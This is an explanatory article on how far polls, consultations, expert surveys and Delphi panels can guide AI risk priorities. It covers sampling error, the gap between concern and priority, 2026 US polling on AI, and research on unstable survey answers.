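# How reliable public, stakeholder and expert surveys are for setting AI risk priorities

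## What surveys, consultations and expert panels on AI risk are

Surveys, consultations and expert panels collect people's views on the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. Governments want this evidence because they cannot deal with every harm at once. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between pursuing fraudsters who clone voices, helping workers who have lost their jobs to AI, investigating discrimination in automated hiring, defending networks against AI-run cyberattacks, and preparing for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down a powerful AI system. Crime statistics help with fraud, but there can be no statistics on a catastrophe that has not happened, so the regulator gathers opinions, such as polls showing that most voters are worried, letters from companies and experts' ratings.

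The results of surveys, consultations and expert panels on AI risk often differ, partly because they are about different things. Concern is how worried people say they are about a harm. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A harm's priority is where it should rank for limited money, attention and legal power. Someone can worry a lot about a harm they think is unlikely, or think a harm is likely and serious but believe the government can do little about it. A regulator has to set priorities, and cannot do so from answers about concern without further argument.

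### Five kinds of evidence

In an opinion poll, a polling organisation asks a sample of the population the same questions and reports the percentage who chose each answer. The 1,320 US adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, can represent a population of more than 250 million because they were chosen partly by chance. In the traditional procedure, described by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022), the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses. The result is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. This is expensive, so many pollsters instead draw respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for a reward. They then weight the sample, counting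 the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily until it resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Both methods can be used online, so "online poll" can mean either.

In a stakeholder consultation, a ministry publishes its proposals and invites companies, civil society groups, officials and citizens to comment by a certain date, without drawing a sample. People reply because they care enough or because their trade association prompted them, so they may differ sharply from those who don't reply, a distortion known as self-selection. The consultation mainly produces arguments and objections, often with a tally of how many respondents favoured each option. A good objection is useful even if only three people raised it, but the tally describes only the people who replied.

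In expert surveys, specialists usually fill in a questionnaire once and on their own. They may rate the severity of harms or estimate the probability that an event will happen before a given year. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, has surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 US adults, which let it compare the two groups' answers. No complete register of AI experts exists, so survey organisers have to decide who qualifies. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the experts Pew surveyed also work in the field they were judging.

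A Delphi study asks a hand-picked, anonymous group of specialists the same questions several times and tells them how the others answered (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). Typically, each participant rates an item, sees the group's ratings and reasons, and then keeps or revises the first rating. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without repercussions. The organisers end up with a set of ratings and a measure of how far the group agrees, but the group can agree and still be wrong if its members share a blind spot. RAND, a US policy research institute, developed the method for military forecasting. Medicine has since adopted it most visibly, and 272 experts took part in one Delphi study of AI risks.

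Most of the public has never studied AI risk, and a deliberative poll is designed to estimate what people would think after some study. Organisers question a representative sample, give its members balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and put questions to experts, and then question them again. This yields two sets of percentages and the change between them, and the later set is the estimate. An ordinary poll is a better source for what voters think today.

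### Respondents and questions

Any of these surveys can go wrong in its choice of respondents or the content of its questions, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

Pollsters can check how well a sample represents the public by asking about facts that official sources also record. The Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared survey answers with 28 such benchmarks on matters such as voting, health and work. The same questionnaire went to six samples of roughly 5,000 US adults each in June and July 2021. Three samples came from probability-based panels, which recruit at random, and three from opt-in sources. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples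 by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from people who said yes to almost anything. Of the opt-in respondents, 8% answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, against 1% or 2% on the probability-based panels. This is a problem for AI polls that ask people whether they agree with statements. The fieldwork is five years old, and the vendors' methods may have changed since.

Faults in the questions are harder to detect, because no official record exists of what people think about AI. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and would not ask about AI recognising patterns in data, because a retired aunt of hers would want to know what data are. Pew also often offers "not sure" as an answer. Around a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions, and a third of adults did when asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally. Most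 surveys offer no such option. Dreksler and colleagues found a "don't know" option on only 11% of the questions they had on file. Without one, respondents who have never thought about the matter must skip the question or invent an opinion, and invented opinions can't be told apart from real ones in the published percentages.

### Margin of error

Published polls usually carry a margin of error, the "wiggle room" that Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe as the range in which the true answer probably falls. It is a measure of luck. If a pollster drew 1,000 people at random on Monday and another 1,000 on Tuesday, the two samples would contain different people and produce slightly different percentages. For a simple random sample, the usual formula for the size of this effect is

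margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a certain answer, written as a fraction. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the value at which the margin is widest, the result is 0.031, or about 3 points either way. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if the pollster repeated the whole exercise many times and drew such a range around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. It also follows that a subgroup of 200 people within the poll has a margin of about 7 points.

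The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for who refused to take part or how the question was worded. In Pew's test, all three probability-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 US presidential election by 8 or 9 points, although a random sample of 5,000 has a margin of under 1.5 points. Pew says this is because people who are active in politics and civic life are still overrepresented on such panels. More respondents of the same sort would not have helped. If a question is loaded, the margin indicates only how close the sample came to the answer the whole population would have given to that loaded question.

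Election polls can be checked for total error because the votes are eventually counted. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 US election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, where chance alone would produce 5%, and Morris concludes that a stated ±3 points means something closer to ±6. AAPOR, the pollsters' own association, also acknowledges in *Building trust through more realistic expectations* that the margin pollsters report is usually too small. The doubling does not carry over directly to polls on AI, because part of the extra error comes from late deciders and from guesses about who will vote, which hardly affect those polls. However, it is much less clear that people know what they are endorsing when they favour "AI safety standards" than when they vote for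 a candidate.

The formula for the margin of sampling error isn't valid for opt-in panels, because nobody knows any respondent's chance of selection. In *Opt-in Online Research*, the US pollster Langer (2026) quotes AAPOR's judgment that a margin of sampling error for such a sample is "misleading". Some pollsters report a credibility interval instead. It has the same plus-or-minus form, but AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) warns that it relies on assumptions that may be difficult to validate.

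### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. A survey is reliable if the same people would give the same answers when asked again, provided nothing relevant had changed in between.

Validity is how well an answer measures what it is used as evidence for. A thermometer on a sunny wall may give the same reading every clear afternoon and measure the wall's temperature well, but it is a poor measure of the air temperature. A poll question can likewise be valid for one use and not for another, so anyone who calls it valid has to say for what use.

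*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a US organisation that polls on AI policy. The institute questioned 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It reported a margin of error of ±4.2 points, although AAPOR objects to reporting one for opt-in panels. In the poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" and 6% disagreed. Even allowing for the panel and for people who agree with everything, this is decent evidence that few US voters object to the idea. The statement did not specify a mechanism. Respondents also did not have to weigh an off switch against, say, more money for fraud investigators, so the 86% is almost no evidence of how much priority they would give it.

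### How opinion evidence enters policy

Six weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Lieu's office, cited the 86% figure as support for requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". That somewhat overstates the evidence of support for the duty on developers. The off-switch question provides no evidence of support for the Secretary's power, which is probably where the political fight would be. The AI Policy Institute's questions about federal oversight found smaller majorities, between 59% and 78%.

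Campaigners use polls more bluntly. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, warns in its subtitle that lawmakers aligned with the industry are "on the wrong side of public opinion". Legislators have their own reasons to look at polls. Yam said on 80,000 Hours that they want to know how much of a worry an issue has become among their constituents, which a poll can measure.

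Between December 2024 and February 2025 the UK government held a consultation on whether AI developers should be free to train their systems on copyright works. It said it preferred a copyright exception from which rights holders could opt out. It received 11,520 responses, and about 80 officials read them all without using AI. According to the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), 88% of those who replied through the online service wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% backed the government's preference. More than 3,000 responses followed templates that interested organisations had circulated. Officials noted that the results partly reflected the large response from creators and the creative industries, and that most technology firms took the opposite view.

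The 88% is worthless as an estimate of British opinion, and the government did not present it as one, but it was very informative about who would fight the proposal and on what grounds. Ministers announced in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the exception was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". They cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in the sector and abroad, so it is unclear how much the consultation responses contributed to the decision.

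### The size of the field and its gaps

The review by Dreksler and colleagues draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. More than half of the surveys date from 2022 and 2023. Of the surveys with information on sampling, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments to make them more representative, and 43% used online samples with neither.

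Surveys on AI have three notable gaps. First, few put the same questions to comparable samples over several years, so trends are hard to see. Germany had a monthly survey of about 1,000 people from 2020 to 2024, and Britain has had several government series, but the reviewers knew of no such tracker in the United States. That has begun to change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center put its core AI questions to a probability-based panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Second, few surveys use measures that have been tested for reliability and validity, and two in three rely on single questions, although combining several would give a more reliable measure. Third, about 75% of the questions went only to people in the Global North, and under 10% went only to people in the Global South. This imbalance may partly reflect the database, whose compilers collected questions in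 English.

The reviewers thought polls up to that point were "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how the public thinks about AI risks, and that researchers would need far more systematic designs to find out.

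## What the public says about AI risks, and when that amounts to a priority

Dreksler and colleagues reviewed surveys up to 2023 and found mixed evidence on whether people felt more positive or more negative about AI. US polls from 2026 are clearer. Negative answers outnumber positive ones, and large majorities say they worry about jobs, privacy and human survival. But nearly all of these answers express concern rather than priorities, so they give a regulator little help in deciding whether to fund fraud investigators or loss-of-control specialists next.

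### Concern and risk estimates

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll phoned randomly generated numbers and asked US adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

These answers don't show how likely respondents think extinction is, since people can be very worried about a remote danger and calm about a probable one. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, restates Quinnipiac's 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Treating worry as belief in a risk is a small inference and probably harmless, since few people worry about things they think impossible. Concluding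 that 73% want the government to deal with extinction before anything else would be a much larger inference.

To get a risk estimate, a pollster has to ask how likely or how bad a harm is. The London firm Public First asked such a question in an online poll of 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

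These are rough estimates. "Significant" may mean 5% to one respondent and 50% to another, and someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity while thinking that it won't. When the US magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 27% and the 63% are shares of people, and neither is the probability of extinction that a risk assessment would need.

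### Where opinion stood in 2026

Pew's series is the most useful for trends. Since 2021 Pew has asked people whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), while the share who were more excited halved from 18% to 9%.

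Pew changed its wording after the first survey, in 2021, which referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining that such programs learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The change probably matters little, because the concerned share was still only 38% in December 2022, when Pew had already adopted the current wording. The share then reached 52% at the start of August 2023, and the three readings since are 51%, 50% and 52%. Almost all of the rise from 37% to 52% therefore took place within eight months, three years ago, and the figure has barely moved since, although the technology has changed enormously.

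Gallup's series with Bentley University gives a similar result. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. The rise over the past year was steepest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain these views. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported in March that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier.

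*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a larger majority on a question about speed, with 64% of adults saying AI is developing too fast, 27% that the pace is about right and 8% that it is too slow. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel on 24–28 September.

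When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in June and July what impact AI would have on the United States over the next 10 years, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one, and 35% an equal mix. On regulation, 68% said the government had done too little and 8% too much. Neither result differed significantly from Annenberg's survey in February and March, but opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys. A local planning authority would learn more from the data centre question than from the general questions about AI.

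Roser compares five surveys and excludes every poll that relied on an opt-in panel. Four of the five are listed below with the exact subject of each question, because much of the variation in results comes from differences in subject.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 and sample | What respondents judged | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, 3,488 | More use of AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
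| Gallup | 4–11 May, 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March, 1,397 | Harm or good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% | None |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |

The fifth survey, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post among 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, asked whether AI was good or bad for society. It found that 17% chose "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". As Roser points out, many people choose a middle answer when they can. When pollsters offered one, 9% to 18% of respondents answered positively, compared with 34% in the Quinnipiac survey, which didn't. In every survey, more people answered negatively than positively.

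### What holds across pollsters

The negative tilt also appears outside Roser's five. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, and 57% said the costs of AI outweigh the benefits, while 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). Expectations about work are at least as consistent. Pew found that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, and Gallup found that 79% expect this over the next 10. Personal worry is much less common. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 29% were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, although 30% of the sample weren't working.

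Two polls that asked about areas of life separately also found the same order of concern, with privacy first, then jobs, then the national economy. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI mostly hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps. The split was 56% to 21% on job creation and 42% to 27% on the national economy. In Annenberg's survey, 69% expected a negative impact on privacy and 6% a positive one. The split was 58% to 12% on jobs and 38% to 19% on the economy. Annenberg warns against reading its areas as a single ranking, because it asked about some in the spring and others in the summer. But the gaps between these three areas are wide enough that a few months would hardly reverse their order.

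Roser's title is a bit too sweeping for questions about particular uses of AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed at least somewhat that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. A government would therefore be wrong to treat the public's general mood about AI as a mandate against medical AI.

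Democrats and Republicans both lean towards concern about AI, but Democrats do so more strongly, and the size of the gap varies between surveys. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, in a release by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, calls the relative lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking". Pew's results fit that description, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The gap is wider in AP-NORC's survey, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, and in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious.

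The American results don't hold for the rest of the world. Gallup found that people with positive feelings about AI outnumber those with negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In the Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries, most American respondents thought AI's impact on society today was mixed, but 35% called it negative and 10% positive (Ipsos, 2026, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*). Respondents in Canada, Australia and Great Britain also tended to be nervous about AI.

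### Four ways of asking what should come first

Pollsters usually ask about one harm at a time, so respondents can say they are very worried about all of them without choosing between them. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, found in 2025 that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. A year later, Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about its threat to human survival. The shares who were at least very concerned were also close, at 41% for the environment and 38% for survival. It is more plausible that this format can't separate the two concerns than that Americans think data centres' electricity use and human extinction deserve equal attention.

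AP-NORC's poll has the same limitation, although its release uses the word "prioritize". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most gave these ratings to minimising environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The ratings give some indication of order, because human control came well ahead of innovation. But a government might have to choose between human control and protecting workers, and respondents rated those about equally.

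In a second format, respondents pick a few issues from a longer list. The Argument asked voters to name their top two, and 6% included AI. Of the 27% who thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, roughly one in 13 (about 2% of the whole sample) put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 17 of all voters. Thinking extinction likely therefore made almost no difference to the ranking. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see the effects in their own lives. The top-two format also has a flaw, because an issue that everyone ranked third would score zero.

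In a third format, people rank harms. Quinnipiac used the simplest version, with two items, in September. Some 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 12% gave no opinion. This is more useful to a regulator than two separate ratings, which would probably both have been high. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the items are, so the 52% may consider misuse far worse than autonomous agents or only slightly worse. The question also measured concern rather than priority.

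The strictest test of whether the public sees AI as a priority is an open-ended question, which gives people no list to choose from. Gallup's telephone interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and record whatever people answer. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that fell under the advancement of computers and technology. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts the September figure at 1%, compared with 30% for the government or poor leadership and 13% for the cost of living. Some people who worry about AI may have said "jobs", but unemployment was also at 1%. Gallup also asked people in 107 countries what they saw as their country's most pressing problem, and Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading answers.

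People name what is bothering them now, so the 1% for AI doesn't measure how much government attention they think it deserves. A danger that the government is already handling, or that hasn't arrived yet, won't come to mind, even if they want someone working on it. National security and terrorism also got 1% each in September, and nobody concludes from this that Americans want the government to stop working on them.

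### What people would give up

None of these four formats includes a trade-off. Quinnipiac did include one when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour and 9% against. This result is weaker than it looks, because most Americans think AI is developing too fast and so want slower development anyway. A trade-off tests whether something is a priority only if respondents would rather avoid the downside. A slowdown also met little resistance when Quinnipiac asked about pace alone. Offered four courses that US companies might take, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

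Politico's mid-September poll came closer to asking respondents to give something up. When the alternative was to keep building because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted to continue. That lead is far smaller than 86 to 9, though part of the drop may come from the measures, since a safety standard is milder than a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. AP-NORC's separate ratings later that month, in which human control rated some 30 points higher than competition with China, would have suggested a clear lead for slowing down.

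Taken literally, the answers look absurd, because nobody benefits from leading a race that ends in extinction. There are several possible explanations, and the published percentages can't be used to distinguish between them. Some respondents may have picked "moderate" without a settled view of the risk. They had heard a great deal about it that week, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had just called for a slowdown. Others may also see falling behind as a grave danger, for instance because they expect a rival to use the technology against the United States. And some may think an American pause wouldn't make them safer, since someone else would build the same systems a few months later.

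Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate risk from AI, and they favoured pausing over continuing by 44% to 40%. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, and they favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. The two groups differed by 10 points on the risk but by 26 points in their margin for a pause, so something other than the perceived size of the risk must account for much of that gap. Politico reported that Trump's voters in particular gave weight to keeping the lead over other countries.

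### How much harm a measure removes

People who think a unilateral pause is futile are making a judgement that no question about concern asks for. They may accept that the harm is enormous and doubt that the proposed measure would reduce it. A priority depends on both:

benefit of a measure = size of the harm × share of the harm that the measure removes

"Size" here means the risk estimate, which combines probability and severity on whatever common scale the government uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss of control has a size of 100 and the best available policy would cut it by 5%, removing 5 units. Suppose also that voice-cloning fraud has a size of 40 and tougher rules for banks and phone companies would halve it, removing 20 units. If the two measures cost the same, fraud is the higher priority, even though it is the smaller harm and most people might well say that loss of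 control frightens them more.

Cost can reverse the order again. If the fraud measure costs ten times as much, it removes 2 per unit of money and the loss-of-control policy removes 5. The ranking also depends on the share of the risk each measure removes, which is often unknown. At equal cost, the two measures in the example would tie if policy could cut loss of control by 20% instead of 5%. The decision may therefore depend on whether, say, mandatory testing of powerful systems prevents more or less than a fifth of the danger. Knowing whether 52% or 73% of the public is worried doesn't help answer that question.

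Someone who takes extinction seriously will object that 100 and 40 are the wrong sizes. If the end of humanity counts for thousands of times as much as fraud, even a measure that removes a tiny share of the risk should take priority. This is a fair objection, and the formula can account for it. In the example, a loss of control of size 400 would tie with fraud at a cut of only 5%. But choosing that size requires a defensible probability as well as a judgement of how bad extinction would be. Opinion polls are a reasonable source for the judgement, which is largely a matter of values, but they describe the probability only in phrases like "significant" and don't measure what share of the risk a given measure would remove.

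### Concern as a reason for action

One reply to this is that a democratic government doesn't need a risk calculation to act on what its citizens fear. People pay for the state and live with its decisions, so if most of them want something done about AI, that is a reason to do it. Fear also harms those who feel it, and it can keep them from using things that would help them, such as medical AI. A risk calculation may also leave out things that people have good reason to care about, such as whether they had any choice about being exposed to a danger, or whether the companies that profit also bear the danger. Nearly three in four Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which an estimate of expected damage would not measure.

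In Annenberg's survey, 68% of respondents, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, say the government has done too little to regulate AI. A minister who ignores them owes them an explanation. Public concern is a good reason for a government to investigate a harm, explain publicly how it is handling the problem, and spend some money on it. It is a poor guide to how much to spend, because more than 70% of people worry about each of many harms, and the budget doesn't grow to match. It also does little for people whose problems are serious but rare or hidden. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never find out, and the public can't worry much about a harm that its victims don't notice. If the aim were to reduce fear, a reassuring advertising campaign would do as well as a safety rule, but few worried people would accept the campaign as a substitute.

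It is also unsafe to infer that the government can wait because so few people name AI among their top issues. Jain, of The Argument, compares the situation with abortion in the United States. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but the damage to Republicans became visible only after the Supreme Court ended it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a colleague on the same broadcast, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI more prominent in the public's mind. A government can follow the public's ranking with some delay when a harm grows slowly, but if the harm is loss of control over AI, a ranking that changes only after the event comes too late to be useful.

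## Whether people hold stable opinions about AI risks

In June 2026, Pew repeated a 2022 question asking Americans whether using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would improve patients' health. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that overall opinion had hardly changed, with 37% now expecting better health and 36% worse. This was partly because age groups had moved in opposite directions. The share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30, while the share expecting better health rose by 8 points to 42% among people aged 65 and over.

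Changes in individual opinions can also cancel out. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved in Pew's surveys since August 2023, but it would look the same if a fifth of respondents had switched to concern and another fifth away from it. To measure reliability in the strict sense, pollsters have to ask the same people the same question twice.

### Converse and the non-attitude

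A US election study asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 were on the same side after two years, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse doubted that the other 7 had changed their minds, because the overall split of opinion barely moved and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had really been changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further over the longer period.

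He concluded that many respondents were giving non-attitudes, answers made up on the spot by people who held no view on the matter beforehand. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate for a National Academy of Sciences panel, sets out Converse's model, in which some people have a fixed view and everyone else in effect flips a coin. The coin-flippers land on the same side twice half of the time. So if h is the share of people with a real view,

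h + (1 − h)/2 = 0.65

and h is 0.30. On a typical question, seven people in ten would have had no opinion at all.

In Converse's data, people's party loyalties were far more stable than their views on any policy, and their views on jobs and racial discrimination were more stable than their views on foreign aid. The least stable answers were about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and utilities, which Converse thought many respondents had never considered before the interview. If the same pattern applies to AI, answers about lost jobs should be more stable than answers about loss of control, though this extrapolates from data more than sixty years old.

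George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested more directly whether people invent opinions. They asked whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which never existed, should be repealed. In their first experiment, published in 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion, while the other two-thirds gave none even though the interviewer didn't offer "don't know" as an answer. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran a similar experiment with three invented issues. They attributed the made-up opinions largely to pressure to answer, which comes from how interviewers ask the question and treat people who say they don't know.

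### Other explanations for unstable answers

The political scientist John Zaller proposed a middle way between the view that people hold real opinions and the view that they hold none. He argued that people receive messages from politicians and the media, accept those that fit their existing outlook, and so collect considerations that may well conflict. When surveyed, they answer from whichever considerations come to mind. Someone with six worrying thoughts about AI and four hopeful ones, who answers according to the first that comes to mind, will say they are worried 60% of the time. Their answers on two occasions will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. For someone with nine worrying thoughts and one hopeful one, that probability is 18%. On this account, unstable answers come from people who are torn, and who may have thought about AI a good deal.

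Zaller later defended this model but conceded that his book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains, those that political elites induce. He thought it had understated the importance of convictions that elites can't easily shape and that people may not be able to express to a pollster. For example, someone may feel strongly that a few companies shouldn't decide everyone's future but still give inconsistent answers about "AI regulation".

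Other researchers blamed the questions for the unstable answers. As Smith recounts, Christopher Achen reanalysed the 1956–60 answers in 1975 and found that the survey instruments were mainly at fault. John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued that people's attitudes are stable but their reported answers vary around them. Smith thought both camps distinguished too sharply between having a firm attitude and having none, because there is a continuum between the two.

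The three rounds of interviews can't easily show whether people who changed their answers had no real opinion or had a fixed view and sometimes misreported it. Under Converse's model, people who switched sides between the first two interviews must be answering at random, so their second answer shouldn't predict their third. The data on the housing and utilities question fitted this almost perfectly. However, the same pattern would appear if everyone had a fixed view and occasionally gave the wrong answer, all at the same rate. Someone who has answered once each way is as likely to have been wrong the second time as the first, so their second answer wouldn't predict their third either.

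### Asking again a few minutes later

In most of the 59 surveys in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), people chose between two options, usually a pair of hypothetical candidates, and met the same pair again after several similar questions. Little could happen in those few minutes to change anyone's mind. In an earlier study with this design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice. On average, 23.0% of people gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. Jenke and King put the figure for a 1948 panel study between 11% and 33%, so decades of work on better surveys don't seem to have reduced the rate.

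They also tested the older explanations. Improving the wording of four questions from a major US election survey made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers. Asking the same leading question first each time also made no significant difference, though it should have brought the same considerations to mind. This is evidence against Zaller's account as the main explanation for changed answers, at least over a few minutes.

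Jenke and King attribute much of the remaining instability to inherent human randomness. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of respondents didn't. This is weaker evidence than asking people the same question again, because respondents who split their votes may be hedging on purpose.

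How often people change their answers also depends on the question and the respondent. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% did on a long question asking for their position on environmental regulation on a seven-point scale. A move from 4 to 5 counts as a change, so the 53% isn't comparable with the 23%. People who spent about two seconds on a choice were no more consistent than coin-flippers, and the rate of change levelled off at 22% for those who took ten seconds or more. The rate was 13 points higher among people who said they were very preoccupied with their own worries than among those who weren't preoccupied at all. None of the questions was about AI, so a rate of about a quarter is only a plausible starting point for polls on AI risks.

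### What a 25% change rate does to a poll

Suppose everyone has a fixed view on a two-sided question and gives the wrong answer with probability e, equally often in both directions and independently each time. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

chance that two answers differ = 2e(1 − e)

Setting this to 25% gives an e of about 14.6%. If t is the share of people who truly hold a view, the share the poll will find is

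poll share = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

A true split of 60:40 then appears as about 57:43, and a true split of 80:20 as about 71:29. Every lead shrinks by roughly 30%, so the largest majorities lose the most percentage points.

Survey totals are much more stable than individual answers. If a pollster asked 1,000 people the same question twice, about 250 would change their answers, but roughly 125 would move each way, so the total would typically shift by only one or two points. Random changes in people's answers therefore can't explain the 14-point jump in concern that Pew recorded in the eight months to August 2023.

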